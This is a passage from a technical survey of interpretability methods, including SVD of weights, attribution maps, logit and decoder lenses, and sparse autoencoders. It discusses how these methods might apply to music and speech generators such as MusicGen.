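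If the idea also holds for music, a generator should separate some properties less cleanly than a speech encoder does, such as instrument and pitch, which depend on each other because a bass guitar rarely plays high notes. Both speech studies also needed labels to compute the averages, so they describe how an encoder arranges known properties and would not have discovered an unknown one.

### Controls for image generators

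Researchers have used SVD to discover controls for image generators without labels. They worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into a complete image in one pass. A GAN is trained against a second network, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

GANSpace (Härkönen et al., 2020) applies PCA to activations. In StyleGAN, a GAN that generates images of faces and other subjects, the first few layers convert a random input vector into an intermediate vector that controls the rest of the network. GANSpace finds the principal components of many such intermediate vectors, then moves a vector along one component at a time. The researcher looks at the resulting images and names the change, such as a different camera angle or an older face.

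SeFa, from Shen and Zhou, gets its directions from the weights. Suppose the generator first multiplies its input vector z by a matrix A. Moving z a distance α along a direction n changes the result by

A(z + αn) − Az = αAn

The size of the change depends only on n, not on the starting point z. A step of length 1 causes the largest change when it is along the first input direction in the SVD of A. Among steps of length 1 perpendicular to that direction, one along the second input direction causes the largest change. If A were the matrix in the worked example, a step of length 1 along (0.71, 0.71) would change the result by 4, and a step along (0.71, −0.71) would change it by 2.

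Both methods rank directions by the size of the change, so a high-ranking direction may alter several things at once. They have been practical for images because one vector controls the whole picture and a person can see the difference at a glance.

GANs for sound, like those for images, use a single vector to generate a whole output. GANSpaceSynth applies GANSpace to GANSynth, which generates short musical sounds, and lets performers use the main directions as controls. MusicGen has no single vector for a whole piece. It computes a new residual stream at each of about 1,500 steps, so an analyst would have to decide at which steps to add a direction and then listen to the whole result.

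### Reading weights in words

Decomposing the weights of classifiers goes back to image recognition networks. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) turned each convolution layer into a matrix with one row per filter. A layer of 64 filters that each cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours becomes a 64 × 27 matrix. They used the directions with the largest singular values to identify the features most important to the network, and only then tried to match them to something a person could recognise, because a network may rely on patterns that nobody would have thought to look for.

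In a language model, the vocabulary offers a quicker way to name a direction. The model's output layer has a row of weights for each word, and multiplying that row by the final residual stream gives the word's score. A write direction has as many numbers as the residual stream, so it can take the stream's place. With three numbers and the write direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the scores might be:

| Word | Output weights | Score |
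|---|---|---|
| fire | (1, 1, 0) | 1.40 |
| table | (0, 0.1, 1) | 0.08 |
| ice | (−1, −0.9, 0) | −1.32 |

The researcher sorts the vocabulary by score and looks for a theme at both ends of the list, because SVD does not determine the sign of a direction. Reversing a read direction and its write direction together gives the same matrix.

*Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that such lists often form interpretable clusters and that researchers can edit the directions behind them. For example, a late attention head in GPT-2 Medium has separate directions for groups of words such as fire and ice. Subtracting σuvᵀ from the head's matrix, where u is the write direction and v the read direction, removes one of them. In a sentence where "fire" is the expected word, removing the fire direction lowers that word's probability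 much more than removing the head's other directions does. But a single removal seldom changes the model's overall behaviour, because other components do similar work. The word lists are also much less informative for query-key matrices, which determine where a head attends rather than what it adds.

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply SVD to the MLPs of the GPT-2 family. They call each pair of directions a detector-effector unit. The detector responds to a pattern in the input, and its response determines how much of the effector the MLP adds. They also measure each unit's direct contribution to a prediction. They report that, because the method involves no training, it finds the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than approaches that train a second network to explain the first.

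CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so researchers can name a direction with whole phrases. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decomposed the value-output matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP image encoder. This gave 4,096 write directions, with 16 heads per layer and 64 directions per head. They mapped each direction into the shared space and compared it with CLIP's text-encoder vectors for a large pool of phrases.

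The single closest phrase can miss part of a direction's meaning, as when the direction stands for a red apple and the pool contains only "red" and "apple". Gentile and colleagues therefore build up a combination of phrases. They take the closest one, subtract its contribution and look for another that matches the remainder, favoring phrases similar to those already chosen. For the first direction of one head, the result included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For a head in the previous layer, it included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". They report that strengthening or weakening selected directions improved CLIP's performance on some tasks without retraining.

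CLAP, a model that music researchers use for evaluation, also has audio and text encoders that share a space, so this method should be fairly easy to try on versions whose audio encoder is a transformer. The results would help explain a classifier, but MusicGen, a generative model, has no text encoder that shares the space of its residual stream.

### Connections between components

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used SVD to find out how one attention head in GPT-2 small affects another head several layers later. They worked with sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found "mover" heads that copy a name to the output and "inhibition" heads that stop the mover heads from attending to the repeated name.

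A composition score estimates from the weights alone how much of what an early matrix W₁ writes falls where a later matrix W₂ reads:

score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖)

Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W. For complete heads, the scores were mostly noise, and pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore scored each of a head's 64 components separately. For one component, W₁ = σuvᵀ, and the formula reduces to

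score = ‖W₂u‖ / ‖W₂‖

The component's singular value cancels out of the score, so a weak component can score as high as a strong one. If W₂ is the matrix from the worked example, ‖W₂‖ = √20 ≈ 4.47. A component that writes along (0.71, 0.71) scores 4 / 4.47 ≈ 0.89, and one that writes along (0.71, −0.71) scores 2 / 4.47 ≈ 0.45.

One or two components now stood out within each inhibition head, and in one head the top component scored five standard deviations above the average. Removing the highest-scoring component from a single head generally reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, but had little effect for one of the four heads.

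Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's output with different amounts of its top write direction. At one end of the scale, the mover head avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, whatever the names were. The direction therefore encodes a name's position, which would be hard to guess from a list of words. However, they knew from earlier work which heads to examine, and they found no comparable channel for a third type of connection, in which an early head affects a later head's keys.

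Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, search for the important directions automatically. They decompose the matrices of every head and MLP and give each direction a mask between 0 and 1. For most of the matrices, a mask of 1 leaves the direction's input unchanged, and 0 replaces it with the input from a slightly altered prompt that has a different answer. Training then adjusts the masks to minimise

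KL(original output ‖ masked output) + λ × (sum of the masks)

The first term penalises any change in the model's predictions, and the second penalises every direction that stays on. If λ is 0.01, turning off a direction lowers the total loss when it raises the divergence by less than 0.01.

On the John and Mary task and two others, a small share of the directions was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour closely. Heads that earlier work had treated as single units contained several overlapping functions. Rescaling certain directions shifted the prediction between "he" and "she". Ahmad and colleagues say some directions remain hard to interpret.

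### Why a singular vector might match a concept

It isn't obvious why the directions SVD finds should relate to a model's concepts. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this question in a small model whose concepts they could observe directly. They trained it to store 20 concepts in 10 dimensions, with an attention head that had to respond when one concept appeared in the current token and another in an earlier token. After training, the head's strongest pair of singular vectors pointed along those two concepts. In a larger version, each of the 20 concept pairs relevant to the head aligned with its own singular vectors.

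They attribute this to two pressures. The head has to respond strongly to the right pair of concepts and weakly to the others, which pulls its main singular vectors towards that pair. The model also has to store its concepts without mixing them up, which pushes the important ones towards being perpendicular.

In real language models nobody can look up the concepts, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence. The score a head gives a pair of tokens r and s is a sum with one term per singular value:

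score = Σₖ σₖ × (r · uₖ) × (vₖ · s)

If singular vectors match concepts, and only a few concepts are involved, a few terms should account for most of the score. In the Pythia-160M language model, one to four terms typically accounted for most of the score in heads involved in the John and Mary task. This concentration developed during training and disappeared when the singular vectors were rotated at random. These results support the idea that singular vectors match concepts, but they don't identify the concepts.

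The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values. This can happen because each term is a singular value multiplied by its two matches. A singular value of 4 with matches of 0.1 and 0.5 contributes 0.2, while a singular value of 0.5 with matches of 6 and 5 contributes 15. An analyst who kept only the largest singular values would discard the second term.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the singular values in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those expected of random matrices. The largest and smallest values differed most clearly from the random case, and their singular vectors overlapped with the main directions of the models' activations. The small singular values therefore also reflect something the models learned.

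Manvi and Tajreen measured how much of an MLP's output lies along its singular vectors. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, they computed the share of the output's squared length along each singular vector, averaged it over real text, and subtracted the share for random directions. They compared SVD of the whole matrix with a "tiled" version that splits the matrix into blocks of columns and decomposes each block.

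| Layer | MLP output, whole matrix | MLP output, tiled | Attention output, whole matrix | Attention output, tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.192 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.107 | 0.097 | 0.346 |
| 12 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 0.090 | 0.202 |
| 18 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.102 | 0.383 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.146 |

Except in the last layer, whole-matrix directions for the MLP captured only about a tenth as much as the tiled ones. The comparison favours tiling somewhat, because Manvi and Tajreen tried several block sizes and kept the best result that passed their criteria. They point out that this kind of measure does not test whether directions are meaningful to humans. Still, the low figures are a reason not to assume that an MLP's strongest weight directions are the ones it uses most.

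### Where the transfer to audio generators breaks down

None of these weight studies decomposed a model that generates audio, so the transfer to MusicGen or CosyVoice3 is untested. The following points are arguments about what we might expect.

The most obvious obstacle is naming the directions. MusicGen's output layer scores codebook entries, so multiplying it by a write direction gives a ranked list of entries, such as "codebook 2, entry 1,530", instead of words. Playing the entries doesn't show what the direction does, because the sound of an entry from a later codebook depends on the entries it corrects. The lists could still be useful for comparing directions, since two directions that raise the same entries probably do similar things.

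PCA on activations has a different weakness, which is that a direction can account for much of the variance without affecting the output. Suppose 80% of the variance in a layer is along a direction that tracks loudness and 20% is along one that tracks harmony. If no later component uses the loudness direction, removing it will have no effect on the music, but only an intervention would reveal this.

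SVD can also find no more directions than there are dimensions. The small MusicGen has room for 1,024 perpendicular directions in its residual stream and 64 in each head. Take three concepts that share two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

No perpendicular pair of directions can match all three concepts. If they occur equally often and one at a time, the activations vary equally in every direction, so the two singular values are equal and SVD could return any perpendicular pair. Franco and colleagues saw some signs of crowding in their small model, where the least important concepts shared singular vectors when a head needed more concepts than it had dimensions. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by allowing more directions than dimensions.

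Singular values that are merely close cause trouble as well. Consider these two matrices:

[[2.01, 0], [0, 1.99]] and [[2, 0.01], [0.01, 2]]

The matrices [[2.01, 0], [0, 1.99]] and [[2, 0.01], [0.01, 2]] differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, and both have singular values of 2.01 and 1.99. Yet the first has singular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), a rotation of 45 degrees. A slightly different set of recordings or a little more training could therefore replace a "piano" direction and a "guitar" direction with two mixtures of them. The plane containing both directions stays the same, so an analyst should treat directions with similar singular values as a group. For activations, repeating the analysis on different halves of the recordings will show which directions are stable.

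A decomposition that pools all time steps gives one fixed set of directions, but the direction for a style may change as a piece progresses.

### Analyses that do not depend on names

Some weight methods don't use the vocabulary, so they may be better candidates for audio. Composition scores, for example, need only the weights of two components. Merullo and colleagues could interpret their scores because they already knew what the heads did. The attention heads that Yu and colleagues linked to musical style in YuE2 could provide a similar starting point.

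Ahmad and colleagues' masks require only two inputs that differ in one respect. An analyst could give YuE2 or MusicGen the same token sequence with and without a style description, then look for the smallest set of directions that preserves the model's next-token predictions. Summing the divergence over all steps would extend the objective to a whole piece. This would identify the directions that respond to the description, but a person would still have to listen to the output to determine what each one does.

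Some singular directions in MusicGen's cross-attention blocks may be possible to label with words. These blocks take in vectors from the T5 text encoder, so the read directions of their value-output matrices apply to representations of the prompt. An analyst could encode many prompts with and without the word "piano" and see which read directions respond to the difference. Each read direction is paired with a write direction in the residual stream. Removing one of these pairs during generation, and comparing the result with the removal of a random pair of similar strength, would test whether it helps produce the sound of a piano.

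## Attribution maps and layer-by-layer readouts

Attribution maps show which parts of a recording raised a classifier's score for "dog". Layer-by-layer readouts show at which layer "dog" became the classifier's top prediction. Both methods start from an output with a name, such as "dog", which is hard to find in a music generator.

### Maps over a spectrogram

Attribution methods come from image recognition, where they highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. They also work on spectrograms, which are grids of numbers like images. The simplest map shows the gradient ∂s/∂x for each cell x, which measures how much the class score s would change if x changed slightly.

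A gradient can miss a cell that matters. Suppose the "dog" score s rises with the energy x in one cell, but only up to a limit, so that s = min(x, 1). If x = 3, a slight change in x has no effect, so the gradient is 0, even though the whole score comes from that cell. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over all values between 0 and x, then multiplies the average by x. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 3, so its average is 1/3 and the cell gets 3 × 1/3 = 1, the full score.

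Relevance propagation divides the score among the neurons that contributed to it, working back one layer at a time to the spectrogram. If two inputs added 4 and 1 to a neuron's activation, they receive 80% and 20% of its relevance.

*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) points out that people find a highlighted spectrogram much harder to understand than a highlighted photograph. It also cites a test from image research in which some gradient methods produced similar maps even after researchers randomised the network's weights or its training labels. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the picture. A drum hit also makes a sharp edge in a spectrogram, so a map that highlights the hit may reveal little about the classifier.

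### Explanations that people can listen to

Several methods turn the explanation back into sound. audioLIME splits a recording into sources, such as vocals, drums and guitar, and tests how the classifier's scores change when some are removed. If the score for "rock" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the guitar but only to 0.85 without the vocals, the guitar matters more to that score, and a listener can play the guitar part on its own.

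*Listen to Interpret* (2022) uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram as a sum of spectral patterns, each with a record of when it is active. These patterns contain no negative numbers, so unlike the directions that SVD finds, they cannot cancel each other and tend to correspond to parts of the sound. A follow-up, *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2023), describes training the interpreter with two losses, one for reconstructing the input from the patterns and one for matching the classifier's decision. Researchers can then remove a pattern and check whether the decision changes.

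Paissan and colleagues' own method, L-MAC, trains a second network to produce a mask M over the spectrogram X. With f for the classifier and y for the class it chose, training minimises

a × loss(f(M ⊙ X), y) − b × loss(f((1 − M) ⊙ X), y) + penalty on the size of M

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell, and a and b are fixed weights. The classifier should make the same prediction from the part the mask keeps, but not from the rest. Because y is the classifier's prediction, not the correct label, the mask can also explain mistakes. L-MAC applies the mask to a full spectrogram and reuses the original recording's phase, so the kept part can be converted back to sound.

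A faithful explanation identifies what the classifier relied on, whether or not it makes sense to a person. Paissan and colleagues measured faithfulness on noisy recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sound.

| Method | Same class from the kept part alone | Higher confidence from the kept part alone | Drop in class score without the kept part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 7% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 13% | 0.3% | 0.07 |
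| Listen to Interpret (one setting) | 15% | 1.6% | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM (gradients at a late layer) | 33% | 8.5% | 0.17 |
| L-MAC | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |

L-MAC scores best, but its training objective closely resembles these tests, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't optimise for them. Even so, the classifier predicted the same class from the kept part alone as from the full recording only 42% of the time. Some of those failures may come from the masking, since a spectrogram with parts removed is unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

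On average, people in a user study preferred L-MAC's explanations. However, training the masks further to improve the sound quality reduced the 36% in the table to as low as 23%, so an explanation can become less faithful even as it becomes more pleasant to hear.

*Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends L-MAC to CLAP, which accepts any phrase as a class. An analyst could use it to find which part of a generated song CLAP matched to "metal". That would help check CLAP as a judge, but it would not explain why the generator produced that part.

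### Attribution without a class score

An analyst has to choose a number to explain before computing a gradient for MusicGen. The obvious candidate is the probability of each token the model generated. A 30-second clip has about 6,000 tokens, and each depends on all the earlier ones, which gives about 18 million pairs of tokens. A typical result, such as token 812 raising the probability of entry 1,530 in the second codebook, would mean nothing to a listener.

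Adding up the log-probabilities gives one number for the whole clip, but its gradient shows what made this exact sequence likely, not what made it sound like jazz. An analyst could instead use an external classifier's score for "jazz", but the gradient of that score can't pass back through the sampling step, because a small change to the model's probabilities usually leaves the sampled token the same and occasionally replaces it with another.

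*AudioGenX* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem with sampling. A generator that draws from its 250 most likely tokens may pick the 250th, while some attribution methods explain the most likely token, so the explanation would be about a sound that isn't in the generated audio.

The words of the prompt do have names, so attribution for audio generators has mostly asked which words led to which sounds.

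### Cross-attention maps

In cross-attention, each position in the sound assigns a weight to every word of the prompt, and the weights add up to 1. Collecting the weights for one word over all positions gives a map of where that word received attention. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) showed such maps for an image generator. *Auffusion* (2024) produced similar maps for a diffusion model that generates sound.

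In *AIBA*, Koh, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether these maps make musical sense. They recorded the cross-attention weights of AudioLDM2, a diffusion model, stretched them over a grid of time and frequency, and compared the result with the frequency bands where each instrument normally has its energy. About 98% of the highlighted area fell inside the expected bands, and the highlighted area covered about 75% of those bands. For bass, attention was concentrated below 250 Hz.

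The method has a mathematical problem, though. Koh and colleagues report averaging the weights over all the words in the prompt. Since the weights at each position add up to 1, that average is the same everywhere (0.1 for a ten-word prompt). The map should therefore be flat, and it is unclear where the structure in their results comes from. Averaging over the instrument's name alone, which they describe as an alternative, would avoid this.

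The maps were flat on a second model, Stable Audio Open. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the way the model combines text and sound, and they leave autoregressive models to future work. Each position in AudioLDM2 belongs to a frequency band, but each step in MusicGen, which is autoregressive, covers all frequencies. A MusicGen map could therefore show only when a word received attention, not at which frequencies.

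Attention weights also encode more than where a sound occurs. *Melodia* (2025) examined AudioLDM2's attention maps for prompts that named 16 instruments, 11 styles and 8 moods. The self-attention maps did not reveal these categories, but reusing the original music's self-attention maps improved editing because it preserved the music's structure over time. Reusing the cross-attention maps lost that structure, and the edited music resembled a new piece generated from the target prompt.

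### Masking the words of a prompt

A large attention weight doesn't prove that a word affected the sound, because the vector copied from that word may make little difference. Kang and colleagues therefore tested the effect of reducing the weights in AudioGen, an autoregressive generator of sound effects that, like MusicGen, uses EnCodec tokens.

For each audio token, a small network assigns each word of the prompt an importance between 0 and 1. AudioGen then computes the next step twice. In one version it multiplies each word's attention weight by the word's importance m, which keeps the important words. In the other it multiplies by 1 − m, which removes them. With e for the normal hidden vector at that step, training minimises

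−cos(e, e with important words kept) + cos(e, e with important words removed) + penalty on the size of m

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is also used to compute CLAP scores. The formula compares only hidden vectors, so the method doesn't need a label for the output. But it assumes that similar hidden vectors lead to similar sounds.

To test the explanations, Kang and colleagues generated new audio for 1,000 prompts with the important words either kept or removed. They then used a sound classifier to measure how much the probability of the original clip's top label changed.

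| Method | Change when important words stay (lower is better) | Change when important words go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, new random seed | 0.128 | – |
| Random importance values | 0.196 | 0.195 |
| Grad-CAM, better of two versions | 0.204 | 0.235 |
| AtMan (weakens one word at a time) | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| AudioGenX | 0.132 | 0.405 |

Grad-CAM and AtMan are barely better than random, while keeping only the words AudioGenX marks as important changes the sound hardly more than a new seed does. As with L-MAC, the best-scoring method is the one that trains for the effect being tested. AudioGenX's masks were also larger on average than those of three of the other methods, although Kang and colleagues describe them as the smallest. A larger mask helps in both tests because it keeps more of the prompt in one and removes more in the other.

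In two clips generated from the same prompt, the word "birds" had an importance of 0.54 in the clip where birds could be heard and 0.14 in the other. When a prompt asked for rain "without thunder", AudioGen produced thunder anyway, and "without" had a lower importance than "thunder". Kang and colleagues suspect that the training captions contain too few negations.

The method explains each token while holding the earlier tokens fixed. If the word "jazz" shapes the first second of a piece and the rest continues in the same style, the method attributes little of what follows to the word. It also doesn't identify which layers or heads respond to the word.

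### The logit lens

The previous section used a language model's output layer to put names to singular vectors. The logit lens applies the same layer to the residual stream h at an earlier layer ℓ:

p = softmax(W × norm(h at layer ℓ))

W is the output layer's weight matrix, and norm is the rescaling step that the model normally applies just before the output layer. The result is what the model would predict if it stopped at the layer being read.

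For example, suppose a speaker says "white lice" and the recogniser's vocabulary has only three words. Leaving out the rescaling step, two layers might give:

| Word | Output weights | Score at layer 20, h = (1, 2) | Probability | Score at final layer, h = (4, 1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lice | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.72 |
| rice | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.26 |
| mice | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

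At layer 20 the more common phrase scores higher, but by the final layer the model predicts what the speaker said. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, but it can only detect information that lies along the directions the output layer uses.

### Whisper from layer to layer

*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman et al., 2025) applied the logit lens to Whisper and to Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model that uses Whisper's encoder. On speech in six languages, the probability of the token each model eventually chose stayed low until about layer 20 of 32, then rose sharply. From around layer 25, the top five candidates also came to sound more like the final choice.

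The logit lens works on Whisper's decoder, which produces text. To examine the encoder, Glazer and colleagues skipped its upper layers and passed an earlier layer's output to the decoder, a method they call the encoder lens. They found it essential to apply the encoder's final rescaling step before decoding.

Up to about layer 22 of the encoder, Whisper mostly produced nothing or isolated punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes produced fluent sentences that began correctly and then departed from the recording. For example, when a speaker said "Yes, I need repose", the output at layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27 the output was often repetitive, and only the last two layers gave correct transcripts. With Qwen2-Audio, the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" appeared in the results for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language. The phrase probably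 comes from a well-known set of acted emotional speech.

Nobody in 390 recordings mentioned kids by a door, so these sentences can't be a record of what the encoder represents at each layer. The decoder has only received the encoder's final output before, and when it gets something else it falls back on phrases from its training. The same could happen in a music generator, where it would be harder to notice because the output would still sound like music.

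Glazer and colleagues also changed activations to find out what causes errors. They synthesised 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, as in "white lice". Whisper got 153 of the words wrong. For each of those sentences, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for white noise. This restored the correct word in 130 cases when the component was in the encoder and in 126 when it was in the decoder. They conclude that the encoder also contributes expectations about likely words. However, they tried every component, so each error had many chances to be corrected. Running the same test on words that Whisper gets right would show how often noise changes a word at random.

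They obtained a more specific result for repetition, a fault in which Whisper writes the same words hundreds of times. In 102 recordings that tend to trigger it, intervening on the cross-attention of decoder layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases. Intervening on a single cross-attention head in layer 18 had a similar effect (78%), while intervening on self-attention or MLP blocks had no measurable effect. This fault is easy to recognise in a transcript, but in generated music a researcher would first have to decide whether a repeated phrase was a fault or an intended part of the piece, such as a chorus.

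### Readouts from audio-language models

*AudioLens* (Yang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) examines single-word outputs. It gave three audio-language models a clip and an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's gender is", applied the logit lens at the sentence's last word, and counted how often the correct label scored higher than the other possible labels. The tests covered gender, language, emotion and animal sounds, with 500 clips for each.

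The score generally rose with depth when a model answered correctly, but peaked at an intermediate layer and then fell when it answered wrongly. A wrong answer means by definition that another label outscored the correct one at the final layer, so the more informative result is the intermediate peak, which suggests that later layers sometimes discard a correct answer.

To test this, Yang and colleagues took the activation from the layer with the most information in failed cases, scaled it, and added it to the activation five layers later. With the best scaling factor, the weakest model's accuracy on animal sounds rose by 16% in relative terms. Its accuracy had averaged about 19%, so it still got most of the animals wrong. Adding activations from randomly chosen layers helped less.

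A readout might also rank an answer highest for reasons unrelated to the sound. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, controlled for this in Qwen3-Omni, a 48-layer audio-language model. They kept a multiple-choice question and its four options the same and changed only the recording, which was the real clip, a different clip of the same kind, or silence. For each version they checked which option ranked highest at the audio positions. The accuracies below are for 140 clips, and chance is 25%.

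| Layers | Real clip | Different clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0% | 31.8% | 38.0% |
| Middle | 40.0% | 32.2% | 21.8% |
| Late | 48.9% | 26.3% | 34.7% |

In the middle layers, the real clip scores much higher than silence, so the recording must contribute to the readout there. Silence may score as well as it does because the lens ranks some answer words highly whatever it is applied to. The swap also corrects for any such bias. Fan and colleagues attribute the scores for silence to the printed options, but this is less likely because the audio comes before the question in the model's input, and an activation can't depend on text that comes later.

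How much the middle layers stand out depends on the comparison. When the real clip is compared with a different clip, its advantage is 9.2 points in the early layers, 7.8 in the middle and 22.6 in the late ones. The signal is also weak. In the middle layers, the median rank of the correct answer was 2,297th out of 152,064 tokens. Fan and colleagues take the best rank over many positions and layers, and only 4–30% of audio positions contain the relevant concept.

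Their most striking example is a clip about a president who had to resign. The model's transcript was garbled, yet the lens showed "water", "gate", "scandal" and "Nixon". They take this as evidence that the model inferred the words, but acknowledge that a failed transcript doesn't prove that nobody said them.

They also tested whether the model uses the information. They took ten clips for which the model answered correctly with the audio and wrongly without it. Copying the audio activations from the early layers into the run without audio restored all ten correct answers. Copying from the middle layers restored nine, and copying from the late layers restored none, because by then the model had already passed on the audio information it used.

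### Speech generators that pass through text

All the models so far answer in text, so their layers unsurprisingly contain words. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models that continue speech with more speech. Each began as a text language model that its developers trained further on sentences that switch between written words and speech tokens, so its output layer scores both text and speech tokens.

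When such a model processed speech tokens, the logit lens favoured speech tokens in layers 0–2, text tokens from there to about layer 25, and speech tokens again in the last few layers. The text was often a transcript of the speech. In the main model, the word being spoken appeared among the top ten candidates at some layer for 62% of words in synthesised prompts and 72% in natural speech. Random words of similar frequency appeared there much less often. The transcript sometimes formed gradually, with "Pakistan" starting as "pack". After "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens showed "London", although the word had not been spoken.

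The models were never trained to transcribe. Sternberg and colleagues trained versions of one model on different data to see where the effect comes from.

| Starting point | Further training | Spoken word in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Text language model | One third mixed sentences | 49% |
| Text language model | Two thirds mixed sentences | 49% |
| Text language model | Five sixths mixed sentences | 3% |
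| Text language model | Speech and text, never mixed | 4% |
| Text language model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | One third mixed sentences | 2% |

The effect requires both a text language model as the starting point and a moderate share of mixed sentences. A version with a low figure may still encode information about the words, because the lens only detects information aligned with the output layer. On the main model, for instance, linear probes recovered 88% of spoken words in the synthesised prompts.

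Versions of the model with a clearer hidden transcript tended to score higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.70). Sternberg and colleagues did not test whether changing the hidden transcript changes the speech, so the model may not depend on the transcript.

This is the nearest thing to a successful logit lens on an audio generator, but the readable words come from the text vocabulary, and the speech tokens still have no readable labels. MusicGen's output layer has no text vocabulary. YuE2 may be a better candidate because it writes its score as text before it generates music tokens. If both stages share an output layer, an analyst could check whether note letters appear in readouts of the middle layers while the model generates sound.

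### Decoding MusicGen's layers into sound

When a model's output contains no words to read, an analyst can convert each layer's prediction into sound and listen to it. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues did this with the small version of MusicGen, in the same study that swapped activations between prompts for different instruments. They adapted the DecoderLens, a relative of Whisper's encoder lens, using EnCodec's decoder to convert the output of each of the 24 layers to audio. They generated four-second clips from 100 prompts for each of four instruments and six genres.

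The classifier from their swapping experiment ranked its 527 labels for every clip. They scored each ranking with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which adds 1 / log₂(rank + 1) for each relevant label and divides the total by the highest possible value. If the only relevant label is "pop music", ranking it first gives a score of 1, third gives 0.5 and 31st gives 0.2.

Instrument scores were fairly stable up to layer 19 and rose over the last four layers. Most genres improved only slightly, and only at the final layer. Electronic dance music (EDM) was the exception, scoring highly from the start and declining towards the end.

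One possible explanation is that MusicGen's training data contains so much EDM that most layers produce something like it by default, and only the final layer adjusts the genre to the prompt. But when Vélez Vásquez and colleagues listened to the clips, they heard distorted and disorganised sound. They suspect the classifier may have labelled it as EDM only because it sounds more like EDM than like classical music or jazz.

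The scoring method also favours EDM, which has six relevant labels, while classical music and pop have one each. A random ranking would score about 0.25 for EDM and 0.14 for the others, so some of EDM's lead would appear even if the clips were pure noise.

We should expect distortion if the conversion only works for the final layer. MusicGen learned to select codebook entries from its final residual stream, and an earlier layer may arrange the same information differently. A wrong choice in the first codebook is especially harmful. In the example from the opening section, choosing (0, 4) instead of (4, 0) as the first entry would change the decoded frame from (3.3, 1.3) to (−0.7, 5.3), which EnCodec's decoder would still turn into sound.

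Vélez Vásquez and colleagues checked whether the final layer is different by averaging each layer's output over time and measuring the distances between these averages. The final layer was far from all the others. This fits the idea that the distortion is an artefact, but distance depends on both the lengths and the directions of the vectors. For example, (1, 2) and (5, 10) point in the same direction but are almost 9 units apart, and rescaling would remove the difference. Comparing directions as well would show whether the final layer organises information differently.

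They propose training a translator, which would convert an earlier layer's vector h into the form that the final layer uses:

h′ = Ah + b

Researchers already do this with text models. For MusicGen, training would adjust the matrix A and the vector b to bring the next-token probabilities from h′ as close as possible to the model's actual output probabilities, for example by minimising the KL divergence. Vélez Vásquez and colleagues left this to future work, and none of the later lens studies described here tries it on a music generator.

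A translator could remove the distortion but, like a probe, it might compute part of the result itself. The tokens that enter MusicGen already come from guitar music, and a translator could learn to continue them without using anything the layers in between compute. An analyst should therefore train another translator directly on the incoming tokens as a baseline. A layer would count as contributing to the guitar sound only if its translated output were more recognisable than the baseline's.

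## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of naming features

Like SVD, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions in a model's activations without labels, but it can find far more directions than the activations have dimensions. Researchers have trained SAEs on MusicGen, CosyVoice3 and several other audio models. Each SAE can yield thousands of directions, called features, and somebody then has to work out what they mean.

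### The encoder, the decoder and the top-k rule

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations from a larger model, whose own weights stay frozen. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list z, with one number per feature, and most of these numbers are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z. In the version that Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, the two steps are

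z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

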